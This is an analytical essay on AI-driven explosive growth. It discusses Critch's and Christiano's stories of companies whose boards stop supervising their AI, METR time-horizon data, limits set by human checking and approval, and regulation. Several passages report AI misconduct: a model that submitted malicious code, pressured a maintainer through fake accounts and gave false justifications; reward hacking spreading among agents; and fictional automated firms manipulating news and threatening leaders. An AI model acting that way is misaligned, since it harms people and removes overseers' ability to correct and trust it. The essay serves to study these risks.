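Typical households would save about 75% according to the Ramsey model. If the economy doubled every year, owners who saved that much would lose most of their relative influence in only 13 years. They would also be about a thousand times richer by then, so they could easily afford food and shelter if prices didn't rise as fast as their wealth. Christiano's argument is therefore a strong reason to doubt that competition alone would starve people who own shares in the companies, but a weaker reason to think they would stay in charge. People without shares would depend on taxes or gifts, and Christiano noted that taxes already move far more money from high savers to low savers than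 his example requires.

Critch agreed that supporting people would take very few resources in the long run, but he worried about the early years, when a small advantage might decide which companies and cultures others copied. He imagined two cultures that both want to preserve human values. A group in one of them that cares only about efficiency builds fully automated companies, and its culture pulls ahead. The other culture copies it to keep up. Eventually the efficiency-minded groups in both cultures work together so well that they overwhelm the cultures they came from.

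Christiano asked why those groups would work together. If American and Chinese companies both make widgets, an American company that gives its methods away to Chinese rivals does worse than one that charges for them, so competition would eliminate the generous companies. Critch answered that two companies might agree to charge each other less if both gained, but that is ordinary bargaining, which companies with human aims can do too. Neither persuaded the other, and Critch said he would try to clear up the confusion in a new post.

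### Boards that stop checking in

Christiano also asked why an aligned chief executive wouldn't simply explain to the board where things were heading. Critch replied that the automated chief executive would at first meet the board regularly so that directors could correct its course. The directors would come to see these meetings as slow and bureaucratic, and would tell it to act without them. It might warn them that its decisions would then match their wishes less closely, but they would tell it to go ahead anyway because their rivals were doing the same.

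Every board could drop the meetings and still regret it. Suppose two rival companies are each worth 10 to their owners while both boards keep the meetings. If one board drops them, its company wins customers and is worth 12, while the other falls to 4. If both drop them, neither wins customers, and each company is worth only 6 because its AI makes choices the owners dislike. Each board gains 2 by dropping the meetings whatever its rival does, so both drop them and their companies fall from 10 to 6.

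In this account, the AI speeds things up by obeying the board's order to stop asking, so it doesn't have to trick anyone. Critch thought the solution was an agreement between companies, and saw competition law as one obstacle. Another reader wondered why the automated chief executives wouldn't propose an agreement themselves, since they would be good at negotiating and would see the problem coming.

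*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) gives a reason voluntary agreements might fail even then. It models competing companies that decide how many workers to replace, knowing that workers who lose their wages will buy less. Suppose replacing one worker saves a company $50,000 but costs ten companies, itself included, $6,000 each in lost profits. That company gains $44,000, while the group loses $10,000. Each company gains by automating whatever the others do, so none has a reason to keep a promise to stop. The BIS paper predicted that a shrinking market would discourage automation, but the companies in this model foresee the fall in demand and automate anyway. However, the model covers how much companies automate and doesn't include boards that give up oversight.

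There is now some evidence of how much time human checks take. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) argues that competition is pushing AI companies to let AI do the work, review it and make decisions about it, because the steps left to people become bottlenecks. It quotes Anthropic's report that sessions with its Claude models spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. Without those waits, a session could finish in as little as a fifth of the time. The speedup for a whole company would be smaller, because one person can supervise several sessions at once.

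The same incentive is much weaker in heavy industry. If a power station takes two years to build, a week-long board review adds about 1% to the schedule. Directors could keep reviewing large physical projects with little delay, even if their companies let AI handle software, trading and contracts by itself. Critch's mechanism would therefore work fastest in sectors that already move quickly, and would do less to speed up mines and steelworks.

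The harm from the missing meetings would depend on how errors accumulate. Critch warned against treating an almost perfectly aligned AI as a perfect one, because 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. Suppose an automated chief executive makes 100 decisions a day, and each preserves 99.99% of what the owners care about. If the losses multiply, 1% is gone after a day and 97% after a year without correction. But the losses might not multiply, because an AI trying to serve its owners would look for signs that it was failing them and could reverse earlier mistakes.

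Christiano therefore said that Critch's chief executive was misaligned by any ordinary standard. An AI that satisfies its owners with each decision while moving further from what they really want is a typical example of what alignment research tries to prevent. One commenter suggested that the dispute might depend on how much work the check-ins take. The AI was only slightly misaligned if a small team can correct it in a couple of days, but Christiano's description fits better if the correction takes a significant share of the human effort that went into training it. A board whose competitors make decisions in seconds could still find a couple of days too long.

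### Whether the machines were obedient

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, made a simpler objection. She thought the disasters happened because the management assistants and automated organisations were not aligned with the people who used or owned them. That would make the disasters ordinary alignment failures involving many systems.

Critch's post supports her. He writes that the companies' true objectives are "large and opaque networks of parameters" left over from training on business practices. When Christiano pointed out that this sounded like misalignment, Critch said he would have called the companies "imperfectly aligned" but accepted the word "misaligned". In the flash economy, without anyone telling them to, automated organisations publish selected news to weaken companies' bargaining positions, give homeowners presents so that they won't support regulation, and send armed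 drones to visit national leaders.

Kosoy saw some merit in Critch's later explanation that AIs serving different people might fail to cooperate. But she argued that people with aligned AI could ask it to design systems that cooperate better. Carl Shulman, another AI researcher, added that honest AI advisers would warn governments well before a catastrophe, and that a few powerful governments could force companies to slow down.

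A week after Critch's post, Christiano published *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), which he said was similar to Critch's story in many ways but presented as a failure of alignment. Rohin Shah, who summarised both stories for other researchers, thought that each combined poor alignment with poor coordination, and that neither would be very plausible if people fixed either problem. Critch agreed, so the production web doesn't show that competition would lead to extinction when every AI reliably serves its owner. The part about boards depends less on poor alignment, since directors can order an obedient AI to work with less supervision than they would like.

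### A hard takeoff or a gradual loss of influence

Critch and Christiano both expect highly automated companies that reinvest heavily, so their disagreement doesn't settle how fast the economy would grow. If Christiano is right about the owners, mines and factories would grow at the same rate as in Critch's scenario, and their products would go where the owners want. This would be ordinary growth, though possibly much faster than today's. If Critch is right, output could look the same for years while people lost control of it.

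The flash economy is a hard takeoff, but only because Critch gives its software and factories extraordinary abilities within about a year. The slow versions are not hard takeoffs, since people have years to respond. In one of them, governments demand regular reports and some citizens call for a shutdown, but these efforts fail because the companies are useful and nobody wants to fall behind by acting alone. In the comments, Critch estimated a chance of 10% or more this century that competing cultures would gradually give up control until humanity died out, which allows for decades of decline.

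Later work mostly develops the gradual version, which doesn't require output to double in a year. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes people losing control through small, sensible-looking decisions that save time or money, until they no longer have the skills to take it back. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) adds that AI systems might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, making necessities unaffordable even while total output rises. Financial markets might also move too fast for people to take part.

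Giving up check-ins can produce some of the effects of a hard takeoff even at a moderate growth rate, because directors have less chance to respond. A company that doubles every year grows by about 6% in a month. A board that meets monthly can notice a bad decision while its effects are still fairly small, but one that meets once a year may find a company twice the size, with new factories and contracts that are hard to undo.

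People's options for responding would also depend on whether the companies still needed them. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) finds that competition between AIs raises the share that people receive, because the AIs bid for their cooperation. But once the AIs no longer depend on people, that cooperation has no value to them, however many AIs there are. In Critch's story, that point could come when the supply chain is complete. The result applies to AIs that bargain for themselves, whereas owners of an obedient AI don't need to offer it anything in return.

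The supply chain might also never get that far. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence over society. A financial crisis, a war or a revolt by unemployed workers could cut off investment and chips for years. An interruption would hurt the production web most if it came early, while its companies still relied on human suppliers.

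## What each view assumes about AI that follows instructions

The companies Critch describes go wrong partly because their directors stop supervising them. Forecasts of fast growth also depend on what AI does unsupervised, even if it appears in their equations as ordinary equipment. The most important assumptions are about how long AI can work without correction, how quickly people approve its plans, what its owners want, and whether it and its owners obey the law.

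### How long AI can work without correction

The best-known measurements come from METR. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model can run unattended. When AI can do a task, it usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

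In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update with tasks well beyond METR's earlier 16-hour limit. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models can now complete work that takes a person about a week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the exact horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere between 17 and 92 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time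 horizons*, found that AI has almost as much trouble with two-minute tasks as with 30-minute ones. Extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

METR's tasks also suit AI unusually well, because most are software problems with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. The November results were weaker on open-ended work. Models designed new AI tests for METR's researchers, who found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

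OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a series of posts about the company's own researchers, gives a better idea of real work. Agents finished 46% of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Results varied widely by type of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports a 75% failure rate on complex code for inference (running a trained model).

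Horizons are much shorter if agents have to succeed 80% of the time. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) extrapolated from benchmark scores to an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the horizon for real work at OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the horizon at Google (about 9 minutes). The gaps shrink to 33 and 41 times when Naam compares benchmark and real-work horizons for the same models. As Naam discusses, some of the tasks that researchers gave the agents may also have been impossible, which would make the agents look worse than they are.

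Task length affects growth because checking takes up people's time. Suppose a person spends five minutes checking each attempt at a job, AI tries again whenever it fails, and the whole workforce does nothing but check. Compared with what those people could do by themselves, the amount of work AI can do is at most

job length × success rate / checking time

| Kind of job | Time a person would need | Success rate | Most work AI could do, compared with the workforce alone |
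|---|---|---|---|
| METR's long tasks | 40 hours | 50% | 240-fold |
| Tasks handed over at OpenAI | about 3 hours | 46% | 17-fold |
| Tasks short enough for 80% success at OpenAI | 12 minutes | 80% | 2-fold |

An economy could double almost eight times before reaching the highest of these limits, but only about once before reaching the lowest. The highest limit is probably an overestimate, because nobody can check a week's work in five minutes. If checking a job took a twentieth of the time a person would need to do it, the limit at a 50% success rate would be tenfold for jobs of any length.

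Retrying a failed task doesn't always help either. METR found that on tasks of roughly two hours, GPT-5, an older model, always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If people had to do a third of all work themselves, output could only triple in the least favourable case (σ = 0).

Agents are not yet reliable enough to run Binder's economy. If horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow tenfold in a year, and checking might soon stop being a serious limit. But Naam finds that the 80% horizon for real work at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than benchmark trends predicted. All these figures are for work done on computers. A robot's mistakes are sometimes easier to notice, such as a beam that doesn't fit, but a bad weld can stay hidden for years and is harder to undo than bad code.

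A high success rate is of little use if AI succeeds in ways its users would forbid. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes a security test in July in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, though no real-world harm resulted. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) found that among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted.

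The checking formula assumes that people recognise a failure when they see one, but successful cheating looks like finished work. If cheating also spreads between agents, mistakes in different factories won't be independent. A thousand robots that all learned to skip the same safety check could fail together, whereas if each skipped 1% of checks at random, the faults would be scattered.

### Waiting for a person to approve

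People still make the largest decisions at AI companies. OpenAI said in September that its agents can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, but that people decide which results to pursue and whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. In an automated economy, people might also insist on approving every new factory, mine and power station.

If finished plants have to stand idle until someone approves them, approval time works like construction time. A one-year approval raises the average lag in Binder's economy from 0.3 years to 1.3. By the lag formula, its growth rate, which would be 0.70 a year without delays, then falls from 0.59 to 0.41:

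r = 0.70 × exp(−0.41 × 1.3) = 0.41

The doubling time rises from 14 months to 20. Growth is still far faster than today's, but a faster economy would lose more:

| Doubling time without any delay | With a one-month approval | With a one-year approval |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 13 months | 19 months |
| 6 months | 7 months | 12 months |
| 1 month | 1.6 months | 5 months |

A one-year wait for approval would therefore make little difference to whether Binder's economy explodes, but it would keep that economy from doubling every few weeks, which Binder considers possible with advanced engineering.

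The effect also depends on when the approval happens. If officials review drawings before construction, no steel or machinery sits idle, and companies can apply a year before they expect to have the materials. With good planning, the approval might hardly slow growth. If officials must inspect the finished plant, the formula applies in full. This rule would be slower but safer, because an inspection would catch faults that no drawing could show.

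The formula assumes that the wait stays at one year. Suppose an agency can review 1,000 plants a year and receives 1,000 applications in the first year, 2,000 in the second and 4,000 in the third. By the end of the third year, 4,000 applications are waiting, which would take the agency four years to review. Unless it hires more people or reviews several plants at once, the economy can add only 1,000 plants a year, so the number of plants grows in a straight line and each doubling takes longer than the last.

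The agency could use AI to check the plans and ask officials to approve only the summary, but the officials would then need to trust that summary. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the July incident in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. It also gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets were simulated. An official who relied on the AI's own explanation could approve a dangerous plan, so independent inspection would still be necessary.

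People might also drop the approvals to keep up with rivals, like Critch's boards that give up regular check-ins. The pressure would grow with the speed of the economy. By the lag formula, removing a one-year wait shortens the doubling time by about a third if the economy would then double every year, and by four-fifths if it would then double every month.

### What the owners want

In a comment on the first part of Binder's series, one reader asked who would be "buying a car every other day". The reader argued that people make things because somebody eventually wants them, so demand should limit growth. Another reader compared the situation to building automated factories on an alien planet, where the factories could keep doubling whether or not the local animals wanted their products. The first reader answered that the argument about demand applied only "as long as humans keep control".

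The alien-planet comparison works for AI that has its own aims, or for an owner who doesn't care what other people want. It doesn't show that factories would expand if robots did only what their owners told them, because someone would then need a reason to order the expansion.

The second reader suggested two such reasons. Owners might compete in an economic or military arms race, or they might want to remake the world to fit an ideology or religion. Neither aim has a natural limit like the one on a household's demand for cars. The first reader thought these were special scenarios, not the normal continuation of today's economy.

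Binder's figures help show how much the owners' wishes would matter. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. An economy that reinvests half its output would double every 20 months. Suppose one group of owners reinvests half its output until output is ten times today's, then builds only enough to replace worn-out machines. A second group wants to stay ahead of a rival, so it reinvests everything and doubles its output every year. Both start with full automation and the right mix of industries.

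| Years after the start | Output if owners want goods | Output if owners want to outbuild a rival |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3 times | 4 times |
| 5 | 8 times | 32 times |
| 8 | 10 times | 256 times |

The robots follow instructions equally well in both columns. In the first column, growth stops after about five and a half years because the owners have what they asked for. If they later wanted 5% more each year, the economy would grow by 5% a year. In the second column, growth continues until the owners stop competing or run out of energy or land. The shortage of consumer demand in the BIS model would slow only the first economy.

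Ten times today's output is a low estimate of what people would want, since it leaves out new products that cheap production would make possible. People might want custom-built mansions and round-the-clock care, to take two of Binder's examples. Even if they wanted 100 times today's output, the first economy would reach that level in about 11 years. Demand would still limit growth eventually, but too late to prevent an industrial explosion.

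After five years, the second group would produce four times as much as the first, and much of its output could be weapons. Owners in the first group, who had wanted only houses and holidays, might then order more factories out of fear. Obedient AI would carry out that order too, so obedience alone would not calm a rivalry.

The owners could also be a small group. Governments have always needed citizens to pay taxes and serve as soldiers, and Binder argues that this has helped keep governments accountable. A state with automated factories and weapons would not need citizens for either. It would resemble a country whose rulers live off oil and can ignore the population. In such a state, most people might prefer the first column of the table but get the second.

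### Whether AI and its owners obey the law

Regulation slows growth only if owners comply or if AI refuses to help them break the rules. AI that follows instructions guarantees neither, because its owner might tell it to start building without a permit. A robot that put the law above its owner's instructions would make the permit requirement much harder to evade.

Factory owners could gain a lot by ignoring approval rules. Suppose two owners run factories like Binder's, and one waits a year for each approval while the other ignores the rule. After five years, the first owner's capital has grown to about eight times its starting level and the second's to about 19 times. Most of the growth would come from the owner who broke the law. In practice, officials could probably stop this, since it is hard to hide a steelworks or a large solar farm. Rules about software would be harder to enforce because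 a company can copy a program without building anything.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, considered whether regulation and alignment could slow growth. They wrote the paper at Epoch AI, before AI agents could do much work on their own. They defined growth as explosive if world output in a year is at least 30% above its previous peak.

Erdil and Besiroglu described three ways in which governments could slow AI. A government could restrict large training runs, ban AI from doing certain work without supervision, or use copyright law to limit training data. Restrictions on large training runs are easier to enforce because the runs need enormous data centres. But Erdil and Besiroglu expected enforcement to become harder as algorithms improved. They cited estimates that the computing needed for a given result halves every 9 to 16 months. At that pace, a training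 run that exceeds a legal limit today would need 23 to 256 times less computing in six years. The government would have to keep lowering the limit and monitoring more computers.

For these reasons, and because AI would bring such large economic and military advantages, they judged it unlikely that regulation would block explosive growth. Their historical evidence was England's attempt to keep its industrial technology to itself. From the 1780s to the 1840s, England banned exports of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but smugglers took machines, blueprints and workers abroad anyway. This is good evidence that a country can't keep a valuable technology secret for long, but weaker evidence about whether countries could agree not to use one, since England was using its machines as much as it could.

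Alignment could slow growth in a different way if companies can't trust AI. They will keep people in charge of important decisions, and those tasks will limit output like any other weak link. Erdil and Besiroglu thought this could plausibly prevent explosive growth if 25% of tasks stayed human and σ was about a third. With those values, the formula for tasks that stay human allows output to rise eightfold. Growth would average about 30% a year, their threshold for explosive growth, if the rise took eight years, and 11% if it took 20. So even these assumptions, which are unfavourable to explosive growth, prevent it only if automation spreads slowly.

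They judged this outcome unlikely too, partly because companies would work hard to solve such a costly problem. Their example of an unreliable AI was a language model that invents references. The cheating and unsanctioned attacks of 2026 are a more serious reason to keep people involved, though they don't show that the share of tasks left to humans will end up as high as 25%.

Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a summary of the same work, lists regulation, alignment and slow automation as the strongest objections. It puts the odds of AI bringing growth of 30% or more this century at perhaps slightly better than even. Potlogea and Ho later suggested that fear of regulation helps explain the gap between real AI investment and the investment in GATE. If so, the prospect of regulation can slow growth before any government passes a law.

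### Would someone say yes?

Binder sums up the case against lasting restraint, that some country would always permit the robots, in four words: "Someone would say yes."

Leicht's *The AI Takeoff Political Economy* describes two cases of restraint in which opposition at home was stronger than the wish to keep up with rivals. Both count against a simple version of this argument. American nuclear power stopped growing after the Three Mile Island accident, and the Soviet Union became more cautious after Chernobyl, although the two countries were rivals. More recently, a dockworkers' union defeated a plan to automate American ports, even though rival countries had already automated theirs.

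But refusing these technologies cost the countries relatively little. They could generate electricity from coal and gas, and their ports still worked. Refusing full automation would eventually cost far more, because in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the output. Nuclear power also fits Binder's claim in one respect, because other countries, including France and China, kept building reactors.

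Erdil and Besiroglu expected AI regulation to resemble nuclear arms control, which has slowed the spread of weapons without stopping it. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, a technology more than 80 years old, but an industrial explosion could begin with a single country.

The pressure to give in would also build gradually. In the one-good version of Binder's transition, an economy that starts automating today is only about 25% larger after two years. A country that waited two years would therefore lose much less than Binder's fourfold figure suggests, and an agreement would be easiest to keep at first.

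A country that said yes would still need advanced chips, and because these depend on ASML's machines, a few governments acting together could hold back a smaller country for years. They would have much less power over China or the United States, and better algorithms would gradually reduce the number of chips needed. Binder's argument is therefore convincing against a permanent worldwide ban, but much less so against a delay of several years.

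### A deliberate wait between models

In November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a delay of this kind in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The legislation he outlined would require a company to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. His plan also includes outside testing and government power to block risky training, but he opposes a general pause.

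The wait would limit companies to four to six much stronger models a year, even if training took no time. Ord proved that a minimum time between generations rules out a singularity. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, the third doubling of software efficiency takes 2.6 months and the fourth about two months. If each doubling required a new model, the wait would begin to slow progress around then, but software efficiency could still grow 16-fold to 64-fold a year.

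Several things could make the wait less effective. People and older models could keep working on the next system while the new model was out of use. Companies might also release many small improvements instead of one large one, unless the law defined "much stronger" carefully. The wait would also do little to slow factories directly, because robots could keep building with the models they already had.

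A wait of 60 to 90 days would mainly provide time for testing. METR says that a time-horizon evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, so there would be time for several rounds. Investigating a serious problem takes longer. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, its staff noticed the Mythos 5 incident on 28 July, and the institute published its study of the causes 87 days later, on 23 October. A 90-day wait would have been just long enough if the problem had appeared on the first day.

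### The assumptions side by side

Most of the growth models don't include AI that has its own aims, so the last column below is inferred from how each model works.

| Case | What AI must do when told | Who decides on reinvestment | If AI is unreliable | If AI has aims of its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binder's automated economy | Do every industrial job, including repairs | The owners, whom the fastest case assumes to reinvest everything | Scrap lowers the growth rate, and human checking could cap output | Factories could grow as fast, but people might not get what they produce |
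| Davidson and Hadshar's industrial explosion | Direct workers, then run robot factories and design cheaper robots | Owners of the factories, who keep expanding | Costs fall more slowly, so doublings shorten less | AI could design factories and robots to suit itself |
| Software feedback (DHHK, Chan and colleagues) | Do AI research with little or no help | AI companies, which choose how much computing to spend on research | People keep some research tasks, which limits the burst | AI could pass its aims on to its successors |
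| Jones and Tonetti's weak links | Do each automated task at least as cheaply as a person | Firms and investors | More tasks stay human, so growth is slower | Firms that notice keep more tasks human |
| The Anthropic Institute's scenarios | Help with 20 to 50% of workers' tasks by 2030, often alone | Investors, who respond to higher returns | People use AI less, and growth moves towards the modest scenario | Firms that notice use AI less; otherwise growth could look normal at first |
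| GATE | Do a rising share of tasks, and eventually all of them | Investors who look ahead | Automation earns less, so investment falls | The return might not go to the investors |
| Moll and Imas's 4 to 5% growth | Be useful, without taking over most work quickly | Firms, which need to expect buyers | Growth could fall below 4% | Cyber incidents could do more damage and discourage use |
| Critch's production web | Run companies with less and less supervision | The companies, once boards stop checking | Errors build up because nobody corrects them | Industry uses up what people need to live |
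| Yudkowsky's hard takeoff | Nothing, because the AI no longer obeys | The AI | A less capable AI might fail and give people a warning | This is already the assumption; with obedient AI, the sudden catastrophe would need another cause |
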